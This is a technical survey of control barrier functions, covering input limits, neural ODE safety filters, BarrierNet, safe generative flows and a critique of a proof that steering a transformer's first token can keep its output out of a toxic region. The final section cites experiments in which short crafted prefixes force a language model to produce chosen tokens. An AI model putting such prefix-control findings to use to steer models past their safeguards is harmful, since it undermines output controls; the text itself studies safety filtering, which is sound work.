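| 2 | 2 − q − 2p | 0.75 | p ≤ 1 |
| 3 | 3 − 2q − 2p | 1 | p ≤ 0.83 |
| 4 | 4 − 3q − 2p | 1.25 | p ≤ 0.75 |

With a gain of 1, the certified set is the region with p ≤ 1/2 and q ≤ 1, which is invariant even if u is held at zero. From (1.25, 0.5), which a gain of 4 appears to certify, q still reaches 1.11 under full braking. High gains certify more states only if strong enough inputs are available. Xiao and Belta's penalty method makes this trade-off systematically by multiplying the class K functions by adjustable weights, which are chosen before the system runs so that the filter's conditions can be met within the input limits.

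Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, build the input limit into the barrier itself. Suppose the allowed inputs can always make h'' at least a, for some positive number a. If h is falling at speed |h'|, it will lose at most h'²/(2a) before it stops falling, just as a braking car covers a distance proportional to the square of its speed. Their barrier subtracts this amount in advance:

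H = h − h'²/(2a) where h is falling, and H = h elsewhere

The lane-keeping barrier in the previous section used the same formula. In the two-variable example, full braking makes h'' at least 2 whenever h is falling, so we can take a = 2. The state (0.8, 0.7) then has H = 0.10, so H certifies it, although h1 with a gain of 2 is −0.3. For q between 0 and 1, H certifies every state that h1 does with a gain of 2, and more. H contains h', so the input appears in its first derivative, which makes H an ordinary first-order CBF as well.

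The formula is more conservative far from the limit. At (1, −3), H is negative, although h1 = 3 and full braking is more than enough to keep q below 1. The constant a is set for the worst case, so the formula leaves out the extra braking from the drift when h is falling quickly. For systems where a single constant is too conservative, Breeden and Panagou simulate a chosen evasive manoeuvre and use the worst value of h along the trajectory. This is similar to the backup method for first-order barriers, and it also depends on choosing a good manoeuvre.

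### Where the input loses its effect

In the two-variable example, L_g h1 is −2 at every state. In many simple problems it is zero at some states, and the second-order condition can fail there even if the inputs are unlimited. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints*, illustrate this with an object on a line. Its position is x, its velocity is v, the input is its acceleration, and it must stay between −1 and 1. The natural barrier is h = 1 − x². Then

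h' = −2xv  
h'' = −2v² − 2xu

At x = 0, the second derivative does not depend on the input. With both gains equal to 2, h1 = 2 there at any velocity, so every state with x = 0 is in the certified set. But the condition on h1 reduces to 2v² ≤ 4, which no input can satisfy when the speed exceeds about 1.41.

The problem also affects nearby states. Suppose the object is moving to the right at speed 2. The filter requires u ≥ 192 at x = −0.01, just before the centre, and u ≤ −208 at x = 0.01. The object is in no danger at either point, since it has nearly a full unit of distance to brake. Ong and colleagues show that a filter of this kind can drive the velocity to infinity in finite time.

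*A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (Lanza, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) shows that no choice of smooth h lets the input affect h'' throughout the interval. h must depend only on x, or the input would appear in the first derivative. It must also be positive inside the interval and zero at both ends, so it has a maximum in between, where its slope is zero and the input has no effect on h''.

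In this case a designer could use two barriers, 1 − x and 1 + x, each of which has relative degree two everywhere. With all gains equal to 2, they require u to lie between −4 − 4x − 4v and 4 − 4x − 4v. That range always has width 8, so the two conditions never conflict. This method works because the interval has only two ends. Tan and colleagues consider an object that must stay inside a circle. The input again loses its effect at the centre, but no finite number of straight edges can reproduce the boundary.

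Tan and colleagues flatten h away from the boundary. They choose a level ξ such that h ≥ ξ at every state where the input has no effect, then replace h with a smooth function of h that rises from 0 on the boundary to 1 at h = ξ and stays at 1 beyond it. In the flat region every derivative is zero, so the condition holds automatically and the filter leaves the input unchanged. Closer to the boundary, the input does have an effect. The new function defines the same safe set, and Tan and colleagues prove that the resulting controller is Lipschitz if inputs are unlimited. The method can't work if the input has no effect at some state on the boundary itself.

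Ong and colleagues keep h as it is wherever h1 ≥ 0 and subtract a penalty only where h1 is negative. One version of their rectified CBF is

H = h − h1² where h1 < 0, and H = h elsewhere

The rectified barrier H is a valid first-order CBF if h1 ≥ 0 at every state where the input drops out of h''. The object on the line meets this requirement, because h1 = 2 at the centre. In the two-variable example, H = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 at (1, 0.5), so with unlimited inputs the rectified barrier certifies a state that the original method missed with the same gain. Because the certified set comes from a single function, the standard results on robustness to model error apply directly, whereas researchers have had to prove such results separately for high-order CBFs.

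The same group later pointed out, in their 2025 paper on adjustable gains, that rectified barriers can produce controllers that change very sharply with the state, and that these may chatter when the filter updates only at intervals. Ong and colleagues instead let the filter choose a multiplier ω on α2(h1). They then need to check states where the input has no effect only if those states lie on the boundary h1 = 0, and the line example has no such states. At the centre with speed 2, raising ω to 2 satisfies the condition, and the filter does not need very large inputs nearby.

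Gessow and colleagues extended this approach in 2026 to safety conditions on a matrix, such as requiring all its eigenvalues to stay positive. With an adjustable gain, the input needs to influence only the smallest eigenvalue, the one closest to violating the condition.

Lanza and colleagues take a different route that doesn't need a model of the dynamics. Their controller measures only the position and velocity. In the simplest case, it keeps the state in the region where

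|v + x/(1 − x²)| < 1

At the centre this allows speeds up to 1 in either direction. At x = 0.5 the velocity must lie between −1.67 and 0.33, and at x = 0.9 between −5.74 and −3.74, so an object near the edge must already be moving quickly back towards the centre. An object at rest at x = 0.9 is outside the region, even though it is safe. Lanza and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a robot arm with seven joints. The region is narrow because the method doesn't use the system's equations, which is a serious drawback when those equations are known, as they are for a neural network with available weights.

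## Barrier constraints on neural differential equations

A neural ODE x' = f_θ(x) provides the equations that a barrier function needs, but it has no control input because its weights θ are fixed after training. In *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, Xiao and colleagues create one by letting some of the weights change while the network runs. Their method, invariance propagation, turns a requirement on the output, h(x) ≥ 0, into a constraint on the last layer's weights, an earlier layer's weights or an external input to the network.

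### Adjusting the last layer

Suppose the last layer of f_θ is linear. The rate of change of the state is then a weighted sum of z, the outputs of the last hidden layer:

x' = θ_P z_P + θ_N z_N

Here θ_P contains the columns of the weight matrix that may change, and θ_N contains the rest. The first-order barrier condition becomes

∇h · (θ_P z_P) + ∇h · (θ_N z_N) + α(h) ≥ 0

where ∇h is the gradient of h. At any given state, z and ∇h are just numbers, so the inequality is linear in θ_P. The adjustable weights play the part of u, and the fixed ones supply the drift. At each step of the numerical solver, a quadratic program finds the weights nearest to the trained ones that satisfy the inequality, and the solver takes its step with those.

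For example, let the state be a single number x with safe set x ≤ 1, and let x' = wz with a trained weight of w = 1. If x = 0.8 and z = 0.5, the barrier condition with a gain of 1 requires 0.5w ≤ 0.2, so the program lowers w to 0.4 for that step. At x = 0.3 with the same z, the limit on w is 1.4, so w stays at 1.

As long as z_P is not zero, adjusting the output weights has the same effect as adding a correction directly to x'. The smallest weight change that changes x' by a vector v is v z_Pᵀ/‖z_P‖², which has size ‖v‖/‖z_P‖. The program therefore picks the smallest v that restores the barrier condition, whichever columns it may adjust.

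### Hidden layers and external inputs

Weights in earlier layers pass through a nonlinear function before they affect x'. If x' = tanh(wx), for instance, the condition for x ≤ 1 is tanh(wx) ≤ γ(1 − x), which is not linear in w. With many weights, this becomes a nonlinear program that is slow to solve at every step. Xiao and colleagues avoid it by giving the weights dynamics of their own:

θ' = Aθ + Bu

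They choose the matrices A and B so that the new input u can steer every weight. The simplest choice is θ' = u.

The weights are now part of the state. In the example, h' = −tanh(wx) contains w but not u. By the chain rule, h'' contains the term −x(1 − tanh²(wx))w', where w' = u. For any network, u enters the second derivative only through θ', and therefore linearly. The result is a second-order CBF on the combined state (x, θ), with w in the role of p from the two-variable example. At x = 0.8 and w = 1, with both gains equal to 5, the condition is u ≤ −4.5. A solver with a step of 0.01 would lower w to 0.955.

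Weights that have moved do not return to their trained values by themselves, so the program includes a Lyapunov condition for each one to pull it back. This condition is soft, so the program can violate it at a penalty when it conflicts with the barrier.

An external input I, such as sensor data, is simpler to constrain if the network has the form x' = f(x) + g(x)I, because the first-order condition then limits I directly. In other networks, the input can first pass through its own linear system, as the weights do.

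Xiao and colleagues argue that suitable class K functions and weights exist whenever h starts above zero, because the weights are usually unbounded. Unbounded weights remove the problem of weak actuators, but they can still lose their effect on h, so the designer has to choose weights that can change every component of the output. Xiao and colleagues also observed that the influence of early layers can fade in deep networks, which they list as a shortcoming.

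### Changing weights during inference

After training, an ordinary network applies the same function to every input. With invariance propagation, the weights depend on the current state, so the guarantee holds only for the network and the quadratic program together, and the original violations return if the program is removed. In the hidden-layer version, the weights also depend on the path so far, so two trajectories that pass through the same x can continue differently. Inputs in a batch, which would normally share one set of weights, each need their own.

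The time to solve the program grows with the cube of the number of adjusted weights, so adjusting a full matrix of a million weights would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations per step. The hidden-layer version doubles the number of variables because it adds a penalty variable for each weight. With only a few constraints, an explicit formula avoids this cubic growth. In the output layer, one can also solve for the correction to x', which has only as many components as the state.

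Other methods do not require solving an optimization problem at run time. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026), a survey, describes work that penalizes violations of the barrier condition in the training loss. A low penalty on the training data does not ensure that the condition holds elsewhere. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) instead builds safety into the architecture of a motion planner. For that design, h = 1 − ‖g(x)‖², where g is a mapping of the state, is a barrier function for any start and goal. This approach requires a specially designed network, whereas invariance propagation can work on one that is already trained.

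### Tests on spirals and simulated robots

Xiao and colleagues trained a neural ODE with 50 hidden units to reproduce a spiral in the plane, with two circles as forbidden regions. The table shows some of their results.

| Adjusted weights | Value of h (must be ≥ 0) | Test error | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.031 | 0.510 | 0.003 |
| 6, output layer | 0.0002 | 0.441 | 0.007 |
| 100, output layer | 0.0002 | 0.442 | 0.025 |
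| 6, hidden layer | 0.003 | 0.393 | 0.025 |
| 100, hidden layer | 0.0009 | 0.391 | 0.057 |

The error barely changes with the number of output weights, as the calculation above predicts. The time grows much more slowly than the cube of that number, presumably because fixed overheads dominate in such small problems.

The circles have a radius of 0.2, so h = 0.0002 means the trajectory clears one by about 0.0005. Xiao and colleagues say their guarantee also covers the time between samples, unlike methods that check only the sampled points. The theorem covers that time if the weights adjust continuously, but the algorithm updates them once per solver step, and a clearance this small leaves little room for error between updates.

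The second test used recorded motion of two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". Each state has 17 numbers, such as joint angles, and 34 constraints keep them within the ranges seen in the data. An upper and a lower limit on the same number never conflict, so these constraints are easy to satisfy together. The plain network violated the limits by up to 1.78, and the adjusted one did not violate them at all. The prediction error stayed at 1.06 for the walker and fell from 2.17 to 2.13 for the cheetah. The guarantee applies to the network's predictions, so a real robot could still exceed its limits if the predictions were wrong.

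### BarrierNet

If the network controls a machine whose equations are known, the barrier can constrain the network's output instead. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) makes the safety filter the last layer of the controller. The earlier layers produce a proposed control input and the gains of a high-order CBF, and the last layer solves the quadratic program. The gains can therefore depend on the controller's observations, which makes the filter less conservative than one with fixed gains.

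Training requires the derivative of the program's solution with respect to the proposal and the gains. BarrierNet obtains it by differentiating the optimality conditions, which requires solving one linear system. For example, in the one-variable system x' = x + u at x = 0.8, the layer outputs the smaller of the proposal k and 0.2γ − 0.8, where γ is the gain. If k = 0 and the gain is 1, raising the gain by 0.1 raises the output by 0.02, and a small change in k has no effect. If the gain is 5 instead, only k affects the output. Training therefore adjusts the gain where the barrier is active and the proposal where it is not. With several inputs, the active barrier removes only the component of the training signal along L_g h.

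In one test, a robot had to steer around a circular obstacle with a 6-metre radius. A plain network collided with it. A fixed-gain filter avoided it but took a wide path around it, while BarrierNet stayed closer to the demonstrated path. BarrierNet also avoided obstacles larger than those in training. In a traffic-merging test where cars had to stay 1.8 seconds apart, BarrierNet sometimes let the gap fall slightly below the limit between updates when its training examples ran along the boundary of the safe set.

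The proof also leaves a gap when the relative degree is two. If the learned first gain p1 varies over time, the derivative of h1 = h' + p1h contains the extra term p1'h. The implementation sets p1' to zero because it works in discrete steps. Whenever p1 is falling, the omitted term is negative, so the layer enforces a weaker condition than the theorem requires.

Xiao and colleagues compared BarrierNet with invariance propagation on the spiral, using 100 trained models for each. When both were applied after training and BarrierNet corrected x' directly inside the neural ODE, each had an error of 0.44, which is consistent with the earlier calculation. When BarrierNet corrected only the finished output, its error was 1.04.

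A harder test compared the methods on driving. A car travelling at 18 metres per second had to overtake one travelling at 13.5, using 100 noisy distance readings from a lidar (a laser scanner). In this test, invariance propagation adjusted the readings that the network received instead of its weights. The safety value in the table is the squared distance between the cars minus a squared safety radius, with a small sideways offset.

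| Method | Trajectory error | Safety value |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 0.46 | −17.26 |
| Fixed-gain filter | 0.96 | 24.60 |
| BarrierNet | 0.34 | 7.69 |
| Invariance propagation | 0.36 | 1.83 |

These results come from 100 cases. Xiao and colleagues count the small margin of 1.83 as an advantage, because the car is less cautious than with the other safe methods. But the barrier uses both cars' positions from other sensors, such as GPS, and the test added noise only to the lidar. If the positions were also noisy, BarrierNet's larger margin could be preferable.

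*Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that BarrierNet also cannot handle systems that are not control-affine, and uses neural ODEs for those. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) notes that BarrierNet's optimization problem may have no solution when its constraints conflict with each other or with the input limits.

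Controlling the input's rate of change, much as invariance propagation does with hidden weights, can help keep the input within its limits. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) enforces the input limits exactly and relaxes only the barrier conditions when necessary. Its optimization program had a solution at all 74,590 control steps of a racing test. Collision avoidance is only approximate because the barrier function is learned.

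### Opt-ODENet

BarrierNet learns from examples that a safe controller has already produced. *Opt-ODENet* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does not need these examples. It simulates the machine's known equations together with the controller as one neural ODE, and trains the controller on the resulting trajectories. A quadratic program enforces the barrier as a hard constraint at each step. A Lyapunov term in the loss, an idea from LyaNet, penalizes the controller whenever it approaches the target too slowly. Progress toward the target is therefore a soft goal, and a conflict with safety cannot make the program infeasible.

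In their main test, a wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle.

| Setting | Mean error | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 0.1587 | Yes |
| Barrier layer added only after training | 0.7088 | No |
| Fixed gain of 5 | 0.3623 | No |
| Fixed gain of 10 | 0.2544 | No |
| Learned gain of 13.38 | 0.2036 | No |

The controller trained without the barrier performed worst once the barrier was active, because it had never learned to get around the obstacle. The benefit of learning the gain is less clear, because the error falls as the gain rises and the test included no fixed gain above 13.38. A second test, in which a car had to keep its distance from the cars ahead and behind, is more informative. Low gains made training fail, apparently because the program became infeasible, and high gains were safe but earned less reward than the learned values in between.

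### Flows that start outside the safe set

The most active later work applies barriers to generative models. Flow matching trains a neural ODE that turns random noise into a finished sample, such as an image or a planned path for a robot. Diffusion models do something similar in many small steps, usually adding fresh noise at each step. *SafeDiffuser* (2023) applied the barrier condition over the time in which the model generates the plan, instead of the time in which the robot moves. *SafeFlow* (2025) did the same for flow matching, using a quadratic program to choose a correction to x'.

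The starting noise usually lies outside the safe set, so forward invariance alone is not enough. The state has to enter the set before generation ends. Only the endpoint matters, and forcing the intermediate states towards safety can damage the result. Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, found that parts of a path can get stuck at the edge of an obstacle, leaving a safe but broken route. In 100 maze trials, this happened in 69% to 100% of runs with three versions of SafeDiffuser. Their method first generates a path without constraints, then corrects it with a barrier that guarantees arrival in finite time. It produced no broken routes, and its fastest version took 0.023 seconds per path, compared with 1.208 seconds for SafeDiffuser.

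*HardFlow* (2025) confirms the perfect safety rate in a maze but reports that SafeFlowMatcher failed to produce safe solutions in a robotic manipulation task. Yang and colleagues had reported safe results on a different manipulation task, block stacking. *HardFlow* also notes that this kind of correction generally needs small time steps, which require more computation.

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, start with a safe set large enough to contain the noise and shrink it on a schedule. If the noise has h = −3, for example, the sample might need h ≥ −1.5 halfway through and h ≥ 0 at the end. They also state the barrier condition for discrete steps:

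next value ≥ (1 − γ × step) × current value

The values are for the shifted barrier, h plus the current allowance. If γ × step is at most 1, a value that starts nonnegative stays nonnegative regardless of what the network does between steps, and proving this doesn't require a differential equation.

In practice, the program replaces the barrier with a linear approximation, so it satisfies the barrier condition only up to an error that shrinks with the step size. Gadginmath and colleagues saw no violations in the final samples but did not bound the accumulated error. *ASAP* (2026) addresses models that generate a sample in very few steps, where a condition on the current rate of change does little to constrain the next state. It constrains the next sample directly, and its safety theorem holds for any number of steps, including one.

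## Steering a transformer through its first token

Invariance propagation changes a network's weights while it runs. A transformer can be controlled with its weights fixed, because attention carries a change in one token to the others. In a December 2025 IEEE paper, Silvestre and colleagues use this to control a language model through its first token. They conclude that steering this token can keep the last one out of the toxic region for almost every choice of attention weights and nearly any smooth toxicity classifier. Their model and their formula for the first token's influence are useful, but the conclusion is too strong, as an example with two tokens shows.

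### The controlled model

Each of the k tokens is a vector yᵢ with n + 1 components. Normalisation confines it to an ellipsoid, the surface where yᵀWy = 1 for a fixed matrix W. If W is the identity matrix I, the ellipsoid is the unit sphere. A token on this surface can only move along it, so the model multiplies every velocity by

Π(y) = I − y yᵀ W

which removes the component that would take the token off the surface. With one attention head, the controlled transformer is

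y₁' = Π(y₁) u  
yᵢ' = Π(yᵢ) (U Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ + F(yᵢ)) for i = 2, …, k

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, which is proportional to the exponential of the score yᵢᵀPyⱼ. The weights for each i sum to one. P and U are learned matrices that vary with depth time, and F is the feedforward part. The paper also divides the weights by a constant, which U can absorb. With several heads, the model sums their contributions.

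*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) studies the same kind of equations without F or u. Silvestre and colleagues add both and show that the resulting equations match one layer of their discrete transformer up to an error proportional to the square of the step size. The ellipsoid is still a simplification of standard layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned scales and shifts. According to Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, this puts the tokens on a sphere if all the scales are equal. They conjecture that with unequal scales the tokens lie on a surface that can be smoothly deformed into a sphere.

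The input u replaces the first token's own motion. In practice, the designer would add one extra token to the start of every prompt and control how it moves from layer to layer, without changing the user's text. Silvestre and colleagues compare this to prefixing, in which a fixed prefix steers the model away from toxic text. To stay close to the original model, a safety filter can use the first token's uncontrolled velocity as the proposed input and change it only when necessary.

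In models that generate text, usually only the first position can influence all the others. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe results for such models without a feedforward part. For example, if U is the identity in every head, all tokens converge to the first token's position from almost every starting state as depth grows without limit. A barrier, however, has to work within a single forward pass.

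### From the toxicity score to the input

The classifier receives the original prompt and the current vector of the last token. It scores the text that would result from adding the token which that vector predicts. Since the prompt stays fixed during a pass, we can write the score as a function c(yₖ) of the last token alone. The barrier is

h = c_max − c(yₖ)

where c_max is the highest acceptable score. Its rate of change depends on the last token's velocity:

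h' = −∇c(yₖ) · Π(yₖ) (U Σⱼ aₖⱼ yⱼ + F(yₖ))

The sum contains the first token's position but not its velocity. The input u therefore has no immediate effect on h, so L_g h = 0 at every state. As in the earlier example with p and q, we need the second barrier h1 = h' + α1(h), whose derivative contains u.

To find out how strongly u acts on h1, suppose the first token moves by a small vector v. Its score with the last token changes by yₖᵀPv, and all other scores stay the same. Let m = Σⱼ aₖⱼ yⱼ be the average that the last token receives through attention. This average changes for two reasons. The moved token contributes a different vector, which adds aₖ₁v. The first token's weight also changes at the expense of the other weights, which adds aₖ₁(y₁ − m)(yₖᵀPv). Multiplying the total by U gives Mv, where

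M = aₖ₁ U (I + (y₁ − m) yₖᵀ P)

With several heads, M is the sum of one such matrix for each head. The feedforward part drops out because F(yₖ) does not depend on the first token. The effect of the input on h1 is therefore

L_g h1 × u = −∇c(yₖ) · Π(yₖ) M Π(y₁) u

From right to left, the input moves the first token along its surface, and this movement changes the last token's velocity through attention, which in turn changes h1 through the classifier's gradient.

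The smallest example has two tokens on a circle, at angles θ and φ. If P = 0, the last token attends equally to both. If U is the identity and there is no feedforward part, the equations become

θ' = u  
φ' = ½ sin(θ − φ)

so the first token pulls the last one towards itself. A simple classifier for this model is c = 1 − cos φ, which treats angle 0 as the cleanest output. With a threshold of 0.5, the last token is safe within 60° of that angle. Then h' = −½ sin φ sin(θ − φ), and the effect of the input on h1 is L_g h1 = −½ sin φ cos(θ − φ).

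### The theorem and its proof

Let S be the set of states with h ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ 0 at the start of the pass, and let D be an open set that contains S. The theorem has two conditions, one on the classifier and one on the first token's influence:

- **Classifier condition:** the gradient of c along the surface is not zero at any state in D outside the interior of S.
- **Influence condition:** at every state in D and every depth time, Π(yₖ)M maps the directions in which the first token can move *onto* all the directions in which the last token can move. A map with this property is called surjective.

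If both conditions hold, h is a second-order CBF. In symbols, there is a class K function α2 such that at every state in D and every depth time some input u achieves

L_f h1 + L_g h1 × u ≥ −α2(h1)

One of the proof's two cases covers states where the gradient of c is not zero. There, surjectivity ensures that some movement of the first token changes h1. Since u has no size limit, it can make the left side of the inequality as large as necessary.

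Where the gradient is zero, the input has no effect on h1, so the drift alone must satisfy the inequality. To ensure that it does, Silvestre and colleagues set α2(h1) = gain × h1. They take the lowest value of h1 at such states, which is positive, and the most negative value of L_f h1, and choose a gain large enough for the inequality to hold even if both occur at the same state. A slightly larger gain leaves some slack in the inequality near these states, so the filter does not need huge inputs there.

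The classifier condition in effect only requires that c have no critical point exactly at the threshold. At a critical point, the gradient of c along the surface is zero, so h' is zero and h1 equals α1(h). If the score there is below the threshold, h and h1 are both positive, so the state is inside S and causes no problem. If the score is above the threshold, the designer can choose D to exclude the state. In the circle example, the critical points have scores 0 and 2, well away from the threshold of 0.5. For an infinitely differentiable classifier, Sard's theorem implies that almost every threshold avoids all the critical scores, so a small change to c_max is usually enough to satisfy the condition.

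The definition that Silvestre and colleagues use also has a small omission. The weights change with depth, so h1 can change even when no token moves, and the definition leaves this change out. Singh and colleagues, who build on the same model, include it in L_f h1. With that correction, the argument works for smoothly varying weights, provided the influence condition holds.

### Almost every weight, at one state at a time

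Silvestre and colleagues remove the influence condition by showing that it nearly always holds. At a fixed state, the determinant of M is an analytic function of the attention weights, meaning it equals a convergent power series around every point. The determinant is nonzero when P = 0 and U is the identity in every head. An analytic function that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random would make M invertible with probability one. They conclude in a corollary that h is a second-order CBF for almost every choice of attention weights.

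The result that almost all weights work at each state does not imply that a trained model's single set of weights works at every state it visits. For example, if x and w are numbers, almost every w differs from any fixed x, but no w differs from every x. Singh and colleagues point out that the exceptional weights may depend on the state and on depth time. They therefore assume surjectivity, which must be checked for the deployed weights over the whole region where the guarantee is supposed to apply.

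With one attention head, we can see where M fails to be invertible. Its determinant is

aₖ₁ⁿ⁺¹ × det U × (1 + yₖᵀP(y₁ − m))

The factor in brackets is zero when the first token's score is exactly 1 below the attention-weighted average score. If the first token then moves directly away from the average m, its vector pulls the average in that direction, but the drop in its attention weight cancels the pull. With two tokens, this happens when the first token's score is 1.28 below the last token's score for itself, which gives the first token an attention weight of 0.22, and neither value is unusual.

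If P is small enough, this can't happen anywhere. On the unit sphere, it is enough that P shrinks every vector to half its length or less. With a larger P, the states where the bracket is zero typically form a surface of one dimension less than the state space. This surface has measure zero, but a trajectory can still cross it, as a path on a map can cross a line. A guarantee that holds with probability one for random states therefore wouldn't protect a trajectory either.

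### Directions lost on the surface

An invertible M is not enough for surjectivity, because M acts on all vectors with n + 1 components, while the first token can move in only n independent directions. The last token can also move in n independent directions, but these usually differ from the first token's.

For example, take P = 0 and U equal to the identity on the unit sphere in three dimensions. Then M is the identity divided by the number of tokens, which is invertible. Suppose the first token is at (1, 0, 0) and the last at (0, 1, 0). The first token can move in the directions (0, a, b). The last token can't move along its own vector, so the projection Π(yₖ) removes the second component and leaves (0, 0, b). The last token can also move along (1, 0, 0), but the first token has no immediate influence on its velocity in that direction.

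The proof by Silvestre and colleagues misses this because it counts the rank of Π(yₖ)M over all vectors, including those that would take the first token off its surface. Over all vectors, Π(yₖ)M sends exactly one direction to zero, M⁻¹yₖ. The map is surjective on the allowed directions only if the first token cannot move that way, which gives the additional condition

y₁ᵀ W M⁻¹ yₖ ≠ 0

At any fixed state, this also holds for almost all weights, by the same kind of argument about analytic functions, so the intermediate result for a single state is still correct. However, the test that Singh and colleagues propose for deployed models checks only that the determinant of M is not zero, and it can pass at states where surjectivity fails. In the circle example, the determinant is never zero, but the first token loses its influence whenever the two tokens are 90° apart.

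### One useful direction

Surjectivity is also more than a barrier needs. Since h1 is a single number, the filter only needs one direction that raises it, which means L_g h1 ≠ 0. In the sphere example, the input loses its effect on h1 only if the classifier's gradient points exactly along (1, 0, 0) or in the opposite direction. Such exact alignment seems unlikely for tokens with thousands of components.

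Even so, no set of weights can satisfy this weaker condition throughout S, unless the classifier is trivial. If we start from a state in S where the gradient of c is not zero and hold every token except the first in place, h1 reaches a maximum as y₁ ranges over the ellipsoid, because the ellipsoid is closed and bounded. Moving the first token to this maximum leaves h unchanged and cannot lower h1, so the new state is also in S. At a maximum, small movements have no first-order effect on h1, so L_g h1 = 0.

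The influence condition must fail at that state as well, because the gradient of c is still nonzero there. The theorem therefore assumes something that is never true. Lanza and colleagues found a similar obstacle for an object confined to an interval.

A controller is also likely to reach these states, because when the filter has to raise h1, it moves the first token in the direction in which h1 rises fastest, towards a maximum.

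Losing influence at some states need not be fatal. With unlimited inputs, the barrier condition is equivalent to requiring that the drift satisfy the inequality wherever the input has no effect, as *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries* (2025) states for first-order barriers. For the transformer, the remaining test is

L_f h1 ≥ −α2(h1) wherever L_g h1 = 0

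The circle example does not satisfy the barrier condition everywhere in S. Suppose α1(h) = h and the last token is at φ = 36.9°, where sin φ = 0.6 and cos φ = 0.8. Suppose also that the first token is 90° ahead, where it pulls the last one towards the threshold as fast as possible. Then h = 0.3, h' = −0.3 and h1 = 0, so the state is in S. The input has no effect on h1 there, and the drift makes h1 fall at a rate of 0.5. The barrier condition requires h1 to change at a rate of at least −α2(0), which is zero for every class K function α2, so no finite input can keep the state in S.

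Changing α1 only moves the problem to a different angle. Between 0° and 60° there is always a point where the first token is 90° ahead and h1 is zero and falling. The example also works on a sphere of any dimension. Small changes to P and U only shift the problematic state slightly. The exceptions to the corollary therefore fill a region of weight space with positive measure, so the claim about almost every choice of weights is false.

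Here the failure affects the certificate more than the safety of the output. The last token moves at a speed of at most ½, so it needs at least 0.8 units of time to reach 60°, and an input of unlimited size can easily turn the first token around before then. The repairs by Ong and colleagues do not apply directly, because the input loses its effect at states where h1 is zero and the drift is unfavourable, and also at states where h1 is negative.

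Shrinking the set works. If the designer also requires the two tokens to stay within 80° of each other, the set no longer contains the state that caused the failure, and the first token has some effect on h1 wherever h1 = 0. The two requirements never conflict on the boundary, and bounded inputs are enough to keep the state in the smaller set. Whether a comparable set exists for a real transformer would depend on its weights.

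### Unlimited speed but limited influence

Adding a feedforward part can make the output itself impossible to protect. Suppose it turns the last token at a constant rate of 2, which a layer with standard activation functions can do exactly:

φ' = ½ sin(θ − φ) + 2

The first token can slow this rotation to a rate of 1.5 but cannot stop it. Even if the last token starts at φ = 0, where the output is cleanest, it passes 60° within 0.7 units of time for any input. Any rotation faster than ½ eventually carries the last token past every threshold.

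The assumption of unlimited input hides this problem because u is only the first token's speed. However fast that token moves, it stays on the ellipsoid, and it contributes at most its attention weight times the length of Uy₁ to the last token's velocity. A car with weak brakes has the same difficulty, but here the limit comes from attention.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, prove a general limit of this kind for an attention head. They treat some tokens as controllable and the rest as fixed, and ask which outputs the controllable tokens can produce at the fixed positions. If the output without control points too far from the desired direction, no choice of controllable tokens can correct it. The possible correction grows at most in proportion to the number of controllable tokens, and also depends on the length of their vectors and on how strongly the fixed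 tokens attend to one another.

Their experiments suggest that short prefixes have considerable influence over complete models. By placing prompts of up to ten tokens before passages from Wikipedia, they made the true next token the most likely one over 97% of the time. When they chose the target token without regard to its original likelihood, they succeeded in about 46% of cases with Falcon-7b, a small language model from 2023. These figures are lower bounds because the search can miss prompts that work. The prompts consisted of ordinary tokens that stayed fixed during the pass, so the experiments do not directly measure what one continuously adjustable token could do. Producing a particular token is also a different task from avoiding a toxic region at every layer.

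A single token's influence may shrink as the prompt gets longer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) explains that a prefix receives little attention weight when the input is long relative to the prefix. Since M contains the factor aₖ₁, a smaller weight means that the filter needs a larger u for the same effect on h1. If a head spread its attention evenly over 500 tokens, the first token's weight would be 0.002, compared with 0.5 in the circle example. Real heads do not attend evenly, so a designer would have to measure these weights for the model and prompts of interest.

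### The conditions for using such a filter

If a designer has found a smaller set on which the barrier condition holds, the prompt's initial state must lie in that set, which restricts its score and the score's rate of change. Singh and colleagues note that the designer can compute both before the pass begins, but neither paper provides a method for prompts that fail the check.

The check may also reject harmless prompts. At the first layer, the last token's vector still mostly represents the last word of the prompt. The classifier scores the token that this vector would predict without further processing, and that token may have little to do with what the model would write.

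The classifier must be smooth enough for the filter to calculate L_f h1, which involves second derivatives of c. Many neural classifiers are not smooth enough because their activation functions have corners. Singh and colleagues suggest using a smooth substitute. If its score never differs from the original by more than 0.05, for example, keeping the substitute below 0.45 keeps the original below 0.5. This margin covers the substitute's error, but not toxic text that the original classifier scores as harmless. The 0.05 bound must also hold everywhere on the ellipsoid, because the filter can push tokens to vectors that no normal text produces.

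Like any depth-time guarantee, this one covers a single forward pass. The next pass needs its own check because it starts from a new state and uses a new score function based on a longer prompt.

The amount of computation looks manageable. The condition on u is a single linear inequality, so the explicit formula for a safety filter applies. Singh and colleagues estimate that computing the derivatives takes a small constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the model's equations. That estimate is for an idealized model, and they have not timed the filter on a pretrained one.

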